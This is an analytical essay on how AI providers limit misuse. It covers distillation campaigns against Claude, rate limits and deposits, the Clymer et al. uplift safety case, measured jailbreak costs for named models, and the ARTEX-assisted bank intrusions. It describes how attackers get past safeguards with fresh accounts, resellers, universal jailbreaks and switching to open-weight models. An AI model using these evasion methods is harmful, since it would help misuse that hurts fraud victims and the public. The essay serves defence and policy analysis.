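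AI has removed most of the protection that the puzzles themselves still gave. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used image-recognition software to solve all the picture puzzles they met in Google's widely used system, whereas earlier attempts had solved about 70%. Making the pictures harder would mainly annoy humans. Google's system also relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a visitor was human. These checks still give some protection, because an attacker has to build up a believable history for each fake visitor, but they track people and so have some of the drawbacks of an identity check.

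### Copying a model through its answers

A company can legitimately use distillation on its own models, but a rival can also use it to copy a model without permission. The rival needs a very large number of answers, so this looks like misuse that a rate limit should contain.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June the company told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen lab, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Lawfare dates that campaign from April 22 to June 5. By September Anthropic had accused seven labs, according to The Hacker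 News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic had also raised its figure for Alibaba, to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

| Activity reported by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
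|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 that day |

An average of 26 exchanges a day per account is well within what an ordinary customer might use. A limit of 200 a day would hardly have affected the spring campaign, unless a small share of the accounts sent most of the exchanges. On the busiest day, Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts under that limit instead of 3,500, but that many were probably available. Anthropic describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that the company banned.

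Alibaba's totals suggest that bans had little effect. The two periods overlap, so at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must fall outside the campaign Anthropic described in June. Either the copying grew after Anthropic exposed it, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

These numbers come from Anthropic, the company making the accusation, which also uses them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had publicly responded by the time of publication. The number of accounts is also uncertain, because the resellers mixed copying with other customers' requests.

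The US government has since made similar accusations. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI said six named companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies describe copying as the core of these companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) objects that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation. It is also hard to say where legitimate use ends. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that American officials and executives base the charge of stealing on how many requests were made and how targeted they were, which are matters of degree.

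Limits can still help a company notice copying. The agencies advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. A copier can avoid these signs by spreading the work over more accounts, but then has to pay for them and hide the connections between them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic now searches for the same kind of prompt across many accounts. It has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used those routes to set up accounts.

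The agencies also suggest that a company subtly alter its answers when it suspects copying, so that the copier gets less from each exchange. This could be more effective than a stricter limit, because buying more accounts doesn't improve the answers. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Deposits and identity checks

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, considers bans a weak defence for now. In the interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026), he points out that Anthropic doesn't let people in China open accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one through a reseller. He suggests that a company could require a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use its latest model. A user banned before spending it all would lose the rest.

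A $500 deposit fixes the weakness that Douceur found in puzzles, which is that an attacker can solve one after another on the same computer. The same money can't back two accounts at once. The deposit is also about 1,900 times the average US price of a phone verification. The 350 million emails in the Storm experiment would have earned enough for five deposits.

A $500 deposit would do less against a rich company. Deposits on 25,000 accounts would total $12.5 million, which Alibaba could afford. And since the deposit pays for use, a banned copier loses only the unspent part. If each exchange cost five cents, an illustrative figure, the average account in Alibaba's spring campaign would have spent about $58 by the end, and Alibaba would have lost around $11 million if every account had been banned then. An account working at the pace of the busiest day would use up its $500 in 12 days, and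 a later ban would cost it nothing. Deposits therefore push copiers towards fewer and busier accounts, which are easier to detect, but the AI provider has to catch them quickly.

Gleave prefers a minimum spend to identity checks because it protects privacy. But a deposit shows only that somebody had $500. If a company knows who is behind an account, it can ban the person and connect accounts that otherwise seem unrelated. It can also give more help to people with a good reason to ask, as OpenAI does with security professionals.

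Neither method helps once a criminal takes over an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole keys to AI services from companies they broke into, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The rightful owner of such a key could have passed any identity check and paid any deposit.

Identity checks also create records that thieves can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A chatbot company's records could be more sensitive, since they might connect a person's legal name to questions about an illness, a crime or a violent partner, and some people would stop asking such questions. The leaderboard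 researchers expected that even a simple login might change how people used Chatbot Arena, because visitors would no longer feel anonymous.

Other people couldn't pass the check because they have no official proof of identity. The World Bank estimated their number at about 850 million in the early 2020s. A $500 deposit would probably exclude even more people, since a large share of the world's population earns less than that in a month. An honest user flagged by mistake could also lose several hundred dollars along with the account. Gleave's version would at least leave older models open to people who can't pay.

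He also proposes letting accounts earn trust under a pseudonym. A new account would get more cautious answers, while one with a long record of harmless use would get the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous requests. For this to work, services that resell access to many companies' models would have to tell each developer which requests come from the same customer. FAR.AI buys much of its own access through one such service, OpenRouter, and Gleave doesn't think the developers know who it is. He sees this as an engineering and business problem, not a research one, but warns that getting the whole industry to cooperate would be hard. Attackers would probably try to buy trusted accounts, as some small vendors already build up social media accounts for resale. Those accounts should cost more than 26 cents, because the seller would have to keep each one out of trouble for months before it was worth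 anything.

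## Effort as a deterrent: who gives up and who goes elsewhere

Phone checks and deposits make an account more expensive, while a block that attackers can bypass with effort mostly makes an answer take longer to get. How well such a block protects people depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying and whether they can get the same help elsewhere.

### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns the first of these into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

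Experts first estimate how many attempts there would be in a year (*a*) and how much damage a successful one would do (*D*). They also estimate how much time attackers are willing to invest, which varies from person to person, and the chance *p*(*t*) that someone who invests time *t* succeeds. The expected damage in a year is then

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time invested. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

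The developer works this out for different versions of the success curve. Call the curve *p*₀ if the developer releases no assistant, *p*₁ if it releases one that answers everything, and *p*₂ if it releases one with safeguards. The uplift is the risk with *p*₂ minus the risk with *p*₀. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains *p*₁, but its definitions call for *p*₀, so this is evidently a misprint.)

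Experts can estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁ from their knowledge of the project and from tests of the model's abilities. To get *p*₂, the developer needs to know how long it takes to get past the safeguards. It hires a red team, a group of people who attack a system in order to test it, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This gives *E*(*r*), the total time spent evading safeguards for *r* requests. A novice who would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, so

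*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

With the safeguards in place, an attacker can still reach any given chance of success, but it takes longer, and some people stop before they get there.

Much of the paper is about making *E*(*r*) accurate. The red team can take the requests in any order, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker could. Its members earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the company. During the main test, the paper's imaginary developer adds a time penalty for each ban instead of actually banning accounts, because real bans would leave the team little time for attacking. A second team measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account. The developer also tries to keep *E*(*r*) high after release by buying up black-market jailbreaks whenever their price falls to what a novice might pay.

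### A project that needs 60 answers

Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a novice can use two a day. The project takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and 90 if safeguards add a day of evasion for each answer. For simplicity, suppose that everyone who lasts long enough succeeds and nobody else does. Suppose also that persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the same fraction of the remaining people gives up each day. The share who last *t* days is then e^(−*t*/30), which is 37% for 30 days and 5% for 90.

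If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the evasion time drops to almost nothing and the share who last long enough returns to 37%. The jailbreak also helps people who have already started. After 45 days, a novice slowed by the safeguards has half the answers and needs another 45 days for the rest. Only 22% of those still trying would last that long. With the jailbreak, they need just 15 more days, and 61% would last. Clymer and colleagues simulate a similar drop and find that, with their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross their threshold, which is longer than the month they give the developer to respond.

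Added effort deters far fewer attackers when a project needs one answer than when it needs many. A one-answer project takes half a day without safeguards and a day and a half with them, so the share of attackers who don't give up falls only from 98% to 95%. To get that share down to 5%, the developer would have to make the answer take about three months to extract. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make where a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

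The exponential distribution matters a lot, and nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers persist. The paper relies on expert surveys. Suppose instead that 90% of the people who try are casual and persist for an average of ten days, while the other 10% average 210 days. The overall mean is still 30 days. The table compares the two groups, also assuming that the project would take 120 days without an assistant.

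| Situation | Days needed | Share who last, if all are alike | Share who last, if a tenth are very persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 36.8% | 13.1% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| No assistant | 120 | 1.8% | 5.6% |

In the second group, the safeguards only halve the number of people who finish. They still remove almost nine-tenths of the uplift, because most of the remaining finishers would have managed without AI. But if the project were impossible for a novice without AI, every finisher would count as uplift, and the safeguards would remove only half of the uplift in this group, compared with 86% in the first. Safeguards that work by adding effort are therefore least reassuring where AI makes the biggest difference to a few very determined people.

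### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make up for this by choosing cautious numbers.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
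4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and just spend more time on evasion.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The second assumption could fail if a very capable assistant attracted people who would otherwise never have tried. A developer can allow for this by using a higher *a*. The third assumption fails as soon as attackers share what they find, which the simulation of a public jailbreak partly accounts for.

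The fifth assumption, that attackers put every question to the same assistant, looks like the weakest, because real attackers can go elsewhere. If 50 of the 60 answers are available from a less protected model, the attacker needs the well-protected one only for the other ten. Evasion then adds ten days instead of 60, the project takes 40 days, and 26% of the people in the first group last long enough. That is about five times the 5% predicted when all 60 questions go to the same place. Because the red team is free to use other models, its results should reflect some of this difference, but only if its members approach the project as an attacker would. A red team paid to break one company's safeguards may not look very hard for ways to avoid them.

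The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but takes the view that an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems right, if only because building one requires a developer to write down how persistent it thinks attackers are.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

In the best-known measurement of *E*(*r*), AISI found that the expert time needed in tests of biological misuse rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first test, but needed a new universal jailbreak in the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

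A universal jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours only has to be developed once, so it would add about a day to the 60-answer project. If a novice took ten times as long, that would be roughly nine working days, and the project would take 39 days instead of 30. The share of attackers who last to the end would drop from 37% to 27%. It would drop to 5% if the obstacle took only a day but came back with every answer. The imaginary developer therefore retrains its classifiers and its model every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered, so that attackers have to repeat at least part of the work after each repair.

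Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models on other subjects, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much work a company has done on its defences.

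*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measures effort in money. FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker using the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
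|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is the estimated minimum an attacker would have to spend, and the true figure could be much higher. It could also be lower for someone with better methods. FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks, not every attack that exists, and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The prices also measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not what one would sell for. Even so, $58 would hardly deter anyone, and $14,000 would deter most people acting alone. Some of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' model could still afford it, since they may have up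 to $30,000.

All four models now have newer rivals. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful abilities, maintains the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 results on chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on GPT. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, but they suggest that there is still a large gap between leading models.

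### Who gives up

Login security offers better evidence about real attackers than AI does. When a login looks suspicious, a service may ask for something more than the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied how well such challenges prevented more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. They separated automated bots, which try stolen passwords in huge numbers, from bulk phishing and from attacks aimed at particular people. Google published these rates for the share of attacks that each challenge stopped:

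| Challenge | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker running a bot through a long list of stolen passwords has no reason to spend time on one difficult account. Bulk phishers could ask each victim for the text-message code as well as the password, and a few did, but they then had to act while the victim was still at the keyboard. Targeted attackers wanted one particular account, so they could not switch to an easier one. Some worked for hack-for-hire groups that charged around $750 an account, and they might keep trying for more than a month. Even so, the text-message code stopped three quarters of targeted attacks.

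Google estimated that only about one user in a million faces a targeted attack, so a control that stops all the bots protects nearly everyone. Judged by the number of hijacked accounts, the text-message code looks like an excellent defence. It looks worse for a journalist or politician whose account someone has paid a hacker $750 to break into. Google recommended that such people use security keys, which come close to blocking phishing outright because they won't respond to a fake website even if their owner has been fooled.

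Some challenges worked poorly even against less determined attackers. Questions that test the account owner's knowledge, such as where they last signed in, stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts, because a phisher can ask the victim for the answer. The challenges also hindered legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in at first, though 97% got in within a short time.

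There is no equally good data on who gives up trying to misuse AI. The login results probably carry over to people who want AI for bulk fraud, because they too want easy success and don't much care where it comes from. We can infer little from those results about someone who wants to build a weapon, since nearly everyone who gets through the first month of such a project has already been more persistent than the average spammer.

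### Delays that outlast the intent

Delay usually protects poorly against harms that take only one success, but it can work when people stop wanting to do harm. Handgun waiting periods are the best-studied case. One shot is enough to kill, and the law only makes the buyer wait a few days for the gun.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared US states before and after they changed their waiting periods, using data from 1970 to 2014. They found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. They also studied a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period on states that had neither a waiting period nor an equivalent background check, and found the effect on homicides there too.

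The evidence on homicide is mixed, however. In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) studied similar changes in state law and found no significant effect on homicides. They did find that delays reduced gun suicides by a few per cent, with no significant rise in suicides by other means, which suggests that few of the people who were delayed switched methods. The case that a short delay saves lives is therefore stronger for suicide, where a crisis often passes.

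Suppose an angry gun buyer's intent to shoot someone lasts two days on average, with durations that follow an exponential distribution. A five-day wait would then outlast the intent in 92% of cases. Waiting-period laws reduce total deaths by far less than that, partly because they can only affect people who have to buy a gun, and many people who shoot someone already own one or can borrow one.

A cooldown on an AI service could work in the same way against people who act on impulse. It might stop somebody who wants to humiliate a colleague tonight but would be ashamed of the idea within days. The wait has to last longer than the anger, and the person must have no quicker way to get the same thing. A cooldown won't help against a plan that takes months, because the planner already has to stay committed through much longer delays.

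### Who goes elsewhere

Criminologists use the word displacement for crime that moves when one target becomes harder to attack. If every deterred burglar walked to the next street, better locks would only change who got burgled. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, and 26% showed displacement. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders weren't sure how far it extended. Where crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

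(The 26% is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared. It doesn't mean that 26% of offenders went elsewhere.)

A West German law shows how few thieves can switch to another target when their usual one becomes riskier. In 1980 the police began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Stealing a motorcycle on impulse became risky, since a thief without a helmet was now easy to notice. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds over the next six years. Car thefts rose by only a small fraction of that drop, although cars were plentiful and needed no helmet. Many of the thieves had apparently wanted an easy ride home, and stealing a car took more skill.

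There are good reasons to expect more displacement among people who misuse AI. A burglar has to travel, learn a new area and perhaps a new method, while someone refused by one chatbot can paste the same question into another within a minute. Displacement studies may also miss offenders who move further away, because they mostly cover nearby places and similar crimes. Still, the reviews are a reason not to assume that everyone switches. Many people who misuse AI are probably opportunists too, and some will stop at the first refusal.

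How much displacement matters depends again on the harm. Suppose a service stops 100 fraudsters who would all have succeeded, 60 of them try a weaker model, and half of those succeed there. The safeguards prevented 70 frauds. Now suppose the service stops 20 people who want to build a weapon, and each has only a 10% chance of switching to another model and succeeding. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 88%. A displacement rate low enough to make a burglary prevention scheme very successful would still leave a safeguard against weapons nearly worthless.

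### The weakest reachable model

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the two situations in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low island where each citizen builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the smallest contribution determines everyone's protection, and raising the highest dyke helps nobody. With other public goods, the contributions add up. If each citizen removes some smoke from the air, every contribution helps.

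FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several, so the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach. On this view, the $14,000 cost of getting past Fable 5's safeguards matters less to the public than the $58 cost for Grok 4.5.

That is right only if attackers know which model has the weakest safeguards and that model is capable enough for what they want. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were leading models, so the claim is plausible for much misuse. It is less plausible for the hardest tasks, which only one or two models may be able to do. Attackers would then have no less protected model to switch to, so the strength of those particular safeguards matters a great deal. Bulk misuse is closer to the smoke example, because some attackers don't switch models and each company that deters its own share reduces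 the total.

Hirshleifer's distinction also affects companies' incentives. If protection depends on the weakest link, a dollar spent on the worst safeguards does far more good than one spent on the best. FAR.AI accordingly published, alongside its prices, a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use. It reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with a known defence. Developers of models with weaker safeguards could therefore close much of the gap without new research, but they would bear the cost while everyone benefited.

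The uplift model compares the risk from a developer's assistant with the risk if that assistant didn't exist, which includes whatever help attackers can get from rival models. If a rival's safeguards cost $58 to break, a second company could release an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards and honestly report almost no uplift. The rival could then report the same, because attackers could use the second company's model instead. Both safety cases would be correct, but neither would protect the public. A regulator could avoid this by asking what the risk would be if every developer's safeguards were as weak as the applicant's.

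### The South Korean bank intrusions

In the autumn of 2026, an attacker used a mixture of tools to break into several South Korean financial companies. CrowdStrike investigated and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source program, released in July 2026, that uses AI agents to test a network for weaknesses and break in. It contains no language model, so the user connects it to one.

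According to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the attacker connected ARTEX mainly to a DeepSeek model. For other work, the attacker used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, running some sessions on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and on xAI's Grok 4.6. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

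Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that by 22 October South Korean regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, with the personal information of roughly 100,000 people exposed. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many companies this attacker reached. Adam Meyers, who heads the team behind the investigation, considers the attacker relatively unskilled and told Moon that the AI had enabled this person to do "all of it."

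Judging by the intrusions, a strict block at one company probably would not have stopped the campaign. Security engineer Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that AI companies' best-known successes against hackers came from closing accounts, a control that "only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer." DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models are open-weight, so an attacker can run them without an account that anyone could close. If Anthropic had refused the request about Telegram groups, the attacker would have found the data somewhat less convenient to sell but would already have had it.

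This is an unclear example of displacement, though. Coker gives no sign that a refusal from Claude drove the attacker to DeepSeek, and price or habit could explain the choice just as well. The targets were also easy. The attacker got in through side systems, including a service for loan brokers and a mobile system for employees, and Meyers attributes the attack's success to their poor security. Vehent says engineers have been reporting such flaws for twenty years. A middling model was enough for these targets, but it might have failed against a well-defended bank, and an attacker who then needed a leading closed model would have faced that model's safeguards.

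Other hackers have also mixed open and commercial tools. Security researchers found a campaign in June 2026 that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek against government and financial systems in four countries, according to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a spying operation that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Vehent also cites a Microsoft report on a group aligned with the Chinese state that used ARTEX and sometimes gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting them. The spies were already skilled, so the tool mainly saved them time.

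ARTEX's author withdrew the AI hacking tool on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings. Copies and a paid edition were still in use by late November, according to an FBI alert covered in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One of the copies contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it, so people who downloaded it to hack others may have been hacked themselves. That risk may deter a few cautious users, but it is a weak substitute for being able to switch the tool off.

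### Can anyone stop a sophisticated attacker?

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla argues that it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He considers the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but thinks attackers and defenders are in an arms race that defenders may never win. His main argument is that current open-weight models lose little ability when people remove the refusals, and that versions without refusals are already widely available. At best, he argues, safeguards on closed models will force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the best.

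One reply is that most attackers aren't sophisticated. The login study strongly supports this, since a simple code defeated every bot and nearly all bulk phishing. AISI's expectation that novices would need far longer than its experts also supports it. Safeguards that stop the great majority of would-be fraudsters prevent a lot of fraud, even though the experts get through. Rescorla's objection doesn't refute this, because it concerns the users who remain.

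The reply is weaker for harms where a single success is enough, because the few attackers who remain may then cause nearly all of the damage. The Korean case weakens it for a different reason. Meyers's attacker was relatively unskilled but could still use a ready-made hacking system, because somebody more skilled had built it and given it away. A hosted model's safeguards deter people who would have to find a jailbreak themselves, but they do much less against people who can download someone else's work. Rescorla also notes that attackers with enough money won't need any expertise in AI.

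The safeguards on closed models therefore still help to the extent that attackers lose something by using an alternative. If an open model is almost as good for the task, attackers mostly just have to pay for the computers. If only the best closed model can do the task, they can't do it at all, at least until open models catch up. Rescorla's "slightly behind" could describe either case, because a lag of a few months makes no difference to somebody writing phishing emails but could be decisive for somebody who needs an ability that appeared last week.

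Rescorla concludes that policy must focus on the consequences of misuse. In the uplift model, this means reducing *D*, the damage from a successful attempt, or lowering all the success curves, including *p*₀. Clymer and colleagues make the same point about measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure. The most useful measure for the Korean companies would have been an ordinary one recommended by Vehent: checking, for every sensitive query, whether the person asking is entitled to that particular record. This check works equally well whether the query comes from Claude, DeepSeek or a person typing by hand.

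## Delay as time to detect and respond

Delay can protect people even from attackers who neither give up nor go elsewhere, if the defender uses the time to notice the attack and stop it. Physical security has long worked this way. According to an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handbook on protecting nuclear sites, attackers can eventually defeat any barrier. A barrier is meant to delay them long enough for somebody to respond.

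The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, brought this idea to computer networks. He recalled in Times Higher Education that he and a companion had worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw, while their hosts were five hours late. The rule is

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long the defender then takes to stop it, which is the response time.

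Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. Robbers can smash the window at once, so *P* is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, so they have 121 seconds to steal what they can, which he calls the exposure time. If the window held for three minutes, the police would arrive before the robbers got in.

Suppose the police need ten minutes. The three-minute delay at the window shortens the robbers' time inside from ten minutes to seven. That helps if they want as much jewellery as they can carry, because they will leave with less of it, but not if they want one particular diamond by the door. A delay too short to satisfy the rule can still reduce a volume harm, but it does very little against a single-success harm.

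Schwartau's example for a computer network has a longer exposure time. A good monitoring system detects the intruder in ten seconds, but it takes two minutes to alert somebody, five for that person to reach a computer and two more to fix the problem. This gives the intruder nine minutes and ten seconds. Alerting somebody can also take as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

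He sets *P* at zero for networks because nobody can say how long their defences will hold. AI developers can estimate *P* slightly better, since red teams measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but it is still close to zero against an attacker who already has one.

### Why the clock starts at the alarm

Suppose a thief needs ten minutes to cut through a fence, three to force a door and four to open a safe, and guards arrive five minutes after an alarm. The thief needs 17 minutes in all, but if the only alarm is on the safe, just four minutes of work remain when it rings, and the guards arrive a minute too late. An alarm on the door would give the guards seven minutes. A fence that took an hour to cut through would give them no more time unless it also had an alarm.

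Nobody responds until somebody notices the thief, so the IAEA counts only the delay after the first detection as help to the response. The fence may still deter some thieves, and a passing patrol may catch one who is slow to get through it.

An attacker who wants to misuse AI may spend months reading, or practising on an open-weight model at home. The AI company sees none of this, so it gains no time to respond. Its response time depends on how much work the attacker still has to do after the company notices.

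The IAEA also doesn't consider detection complete until someone has assessed the cause of the alarm. A classifier can flag a request almost instantly, but if the company waits for a human reviewer before it acts, *D* includes the time the flag spends in the queue.

### Bans and fresh accounts

A ban is the usual response to misuse on a hosted service. Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, and each failure has a 0.05 chance of getting the account banned. The attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance that success comes first is

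0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

An account lasts about 20 attempts on average and gives an attacker a 1.96% chance of success. With 50 fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 63% (1 − (1 − 0.0196)⁵⁰). At the average US price of a phone verification, the 50 accounts would cost $13.

The calculation assumes the ban takes effect immediately. The next table shows what happens if the account keeps working for a while after the company first flags it.

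| When the ban takes effect | Chance that one account succeeds | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2% | 63% |
| After 10 more attempts | 3% | 77% |
| After 100 more attempts | 11% | Over 99% |

An automated attacker could make 100 attempts during a reviewer's lunch break. Faster bans therefore help, but even immediate bans leave the attacker with a 63% chance of success. Catching failures twice as often, so that each has a 0.10 chance of leading to a ban, would reduce that to 39%. Recognising the attacker would help much more. If the company could link all 50 accounts to the same person and close them together after the first ban, the chance of success would stay at 2%.

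Bans are more effective when the attacker needs many answers. In the same example, each account yields about 0.02 successes on average before it is banned, so someone who needs ten would use up about 500 accounts. Each ban also gives the company another chance to notice a pattern.

### One month to repair a safeguard

Clymer and colleagues apply the timing rule to AI in the safety case that contains their uplift model. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing its safeguards after release. If the tests show that risk is on course to exceed an acceptable threshold, the developer has one month to correct this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. The researchers call the one-month figure arbitrary and expect a real developer to substitute its own cautious estimate. They also recommend practising the response before release.

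The researchers simulate the worst case to see whether a month is fast enough. Novices start their projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. People who are partway through keep their progress and continue as if the assistant had no safeguards. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the rate of successful attacks changes.

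In terms of Schwartau's rule, *P* is the three months that the simulated risk takes to cross the threshold and *R* is one month, which leaves two months for *D*. That should be enough time to detect a jailbreak posted on social media, since the developer's red team looks there, but it may not be enough if the finder keeps the jailbreak private or shares it with a few friends.

The three months also don't guarantee safety. Risk starts rising as soon as the jailbreak appears, because somebody who was nearly finished can now finish sooner. The threshold is only the level of expected harm the developer has decided to accept. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. If a well-publicised jailbreak attracted more people, the risk would cross the threshold earlier.

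The developer in the safety case also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, so it doesn't wait a month for every repair. The experts in the example judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that the developer discovers and repairs within a day gives the novice at most three useful answers. A project that needs 60 answers would take at least 20 such jailbreaks, one after another, while a project that needs three would take only one.

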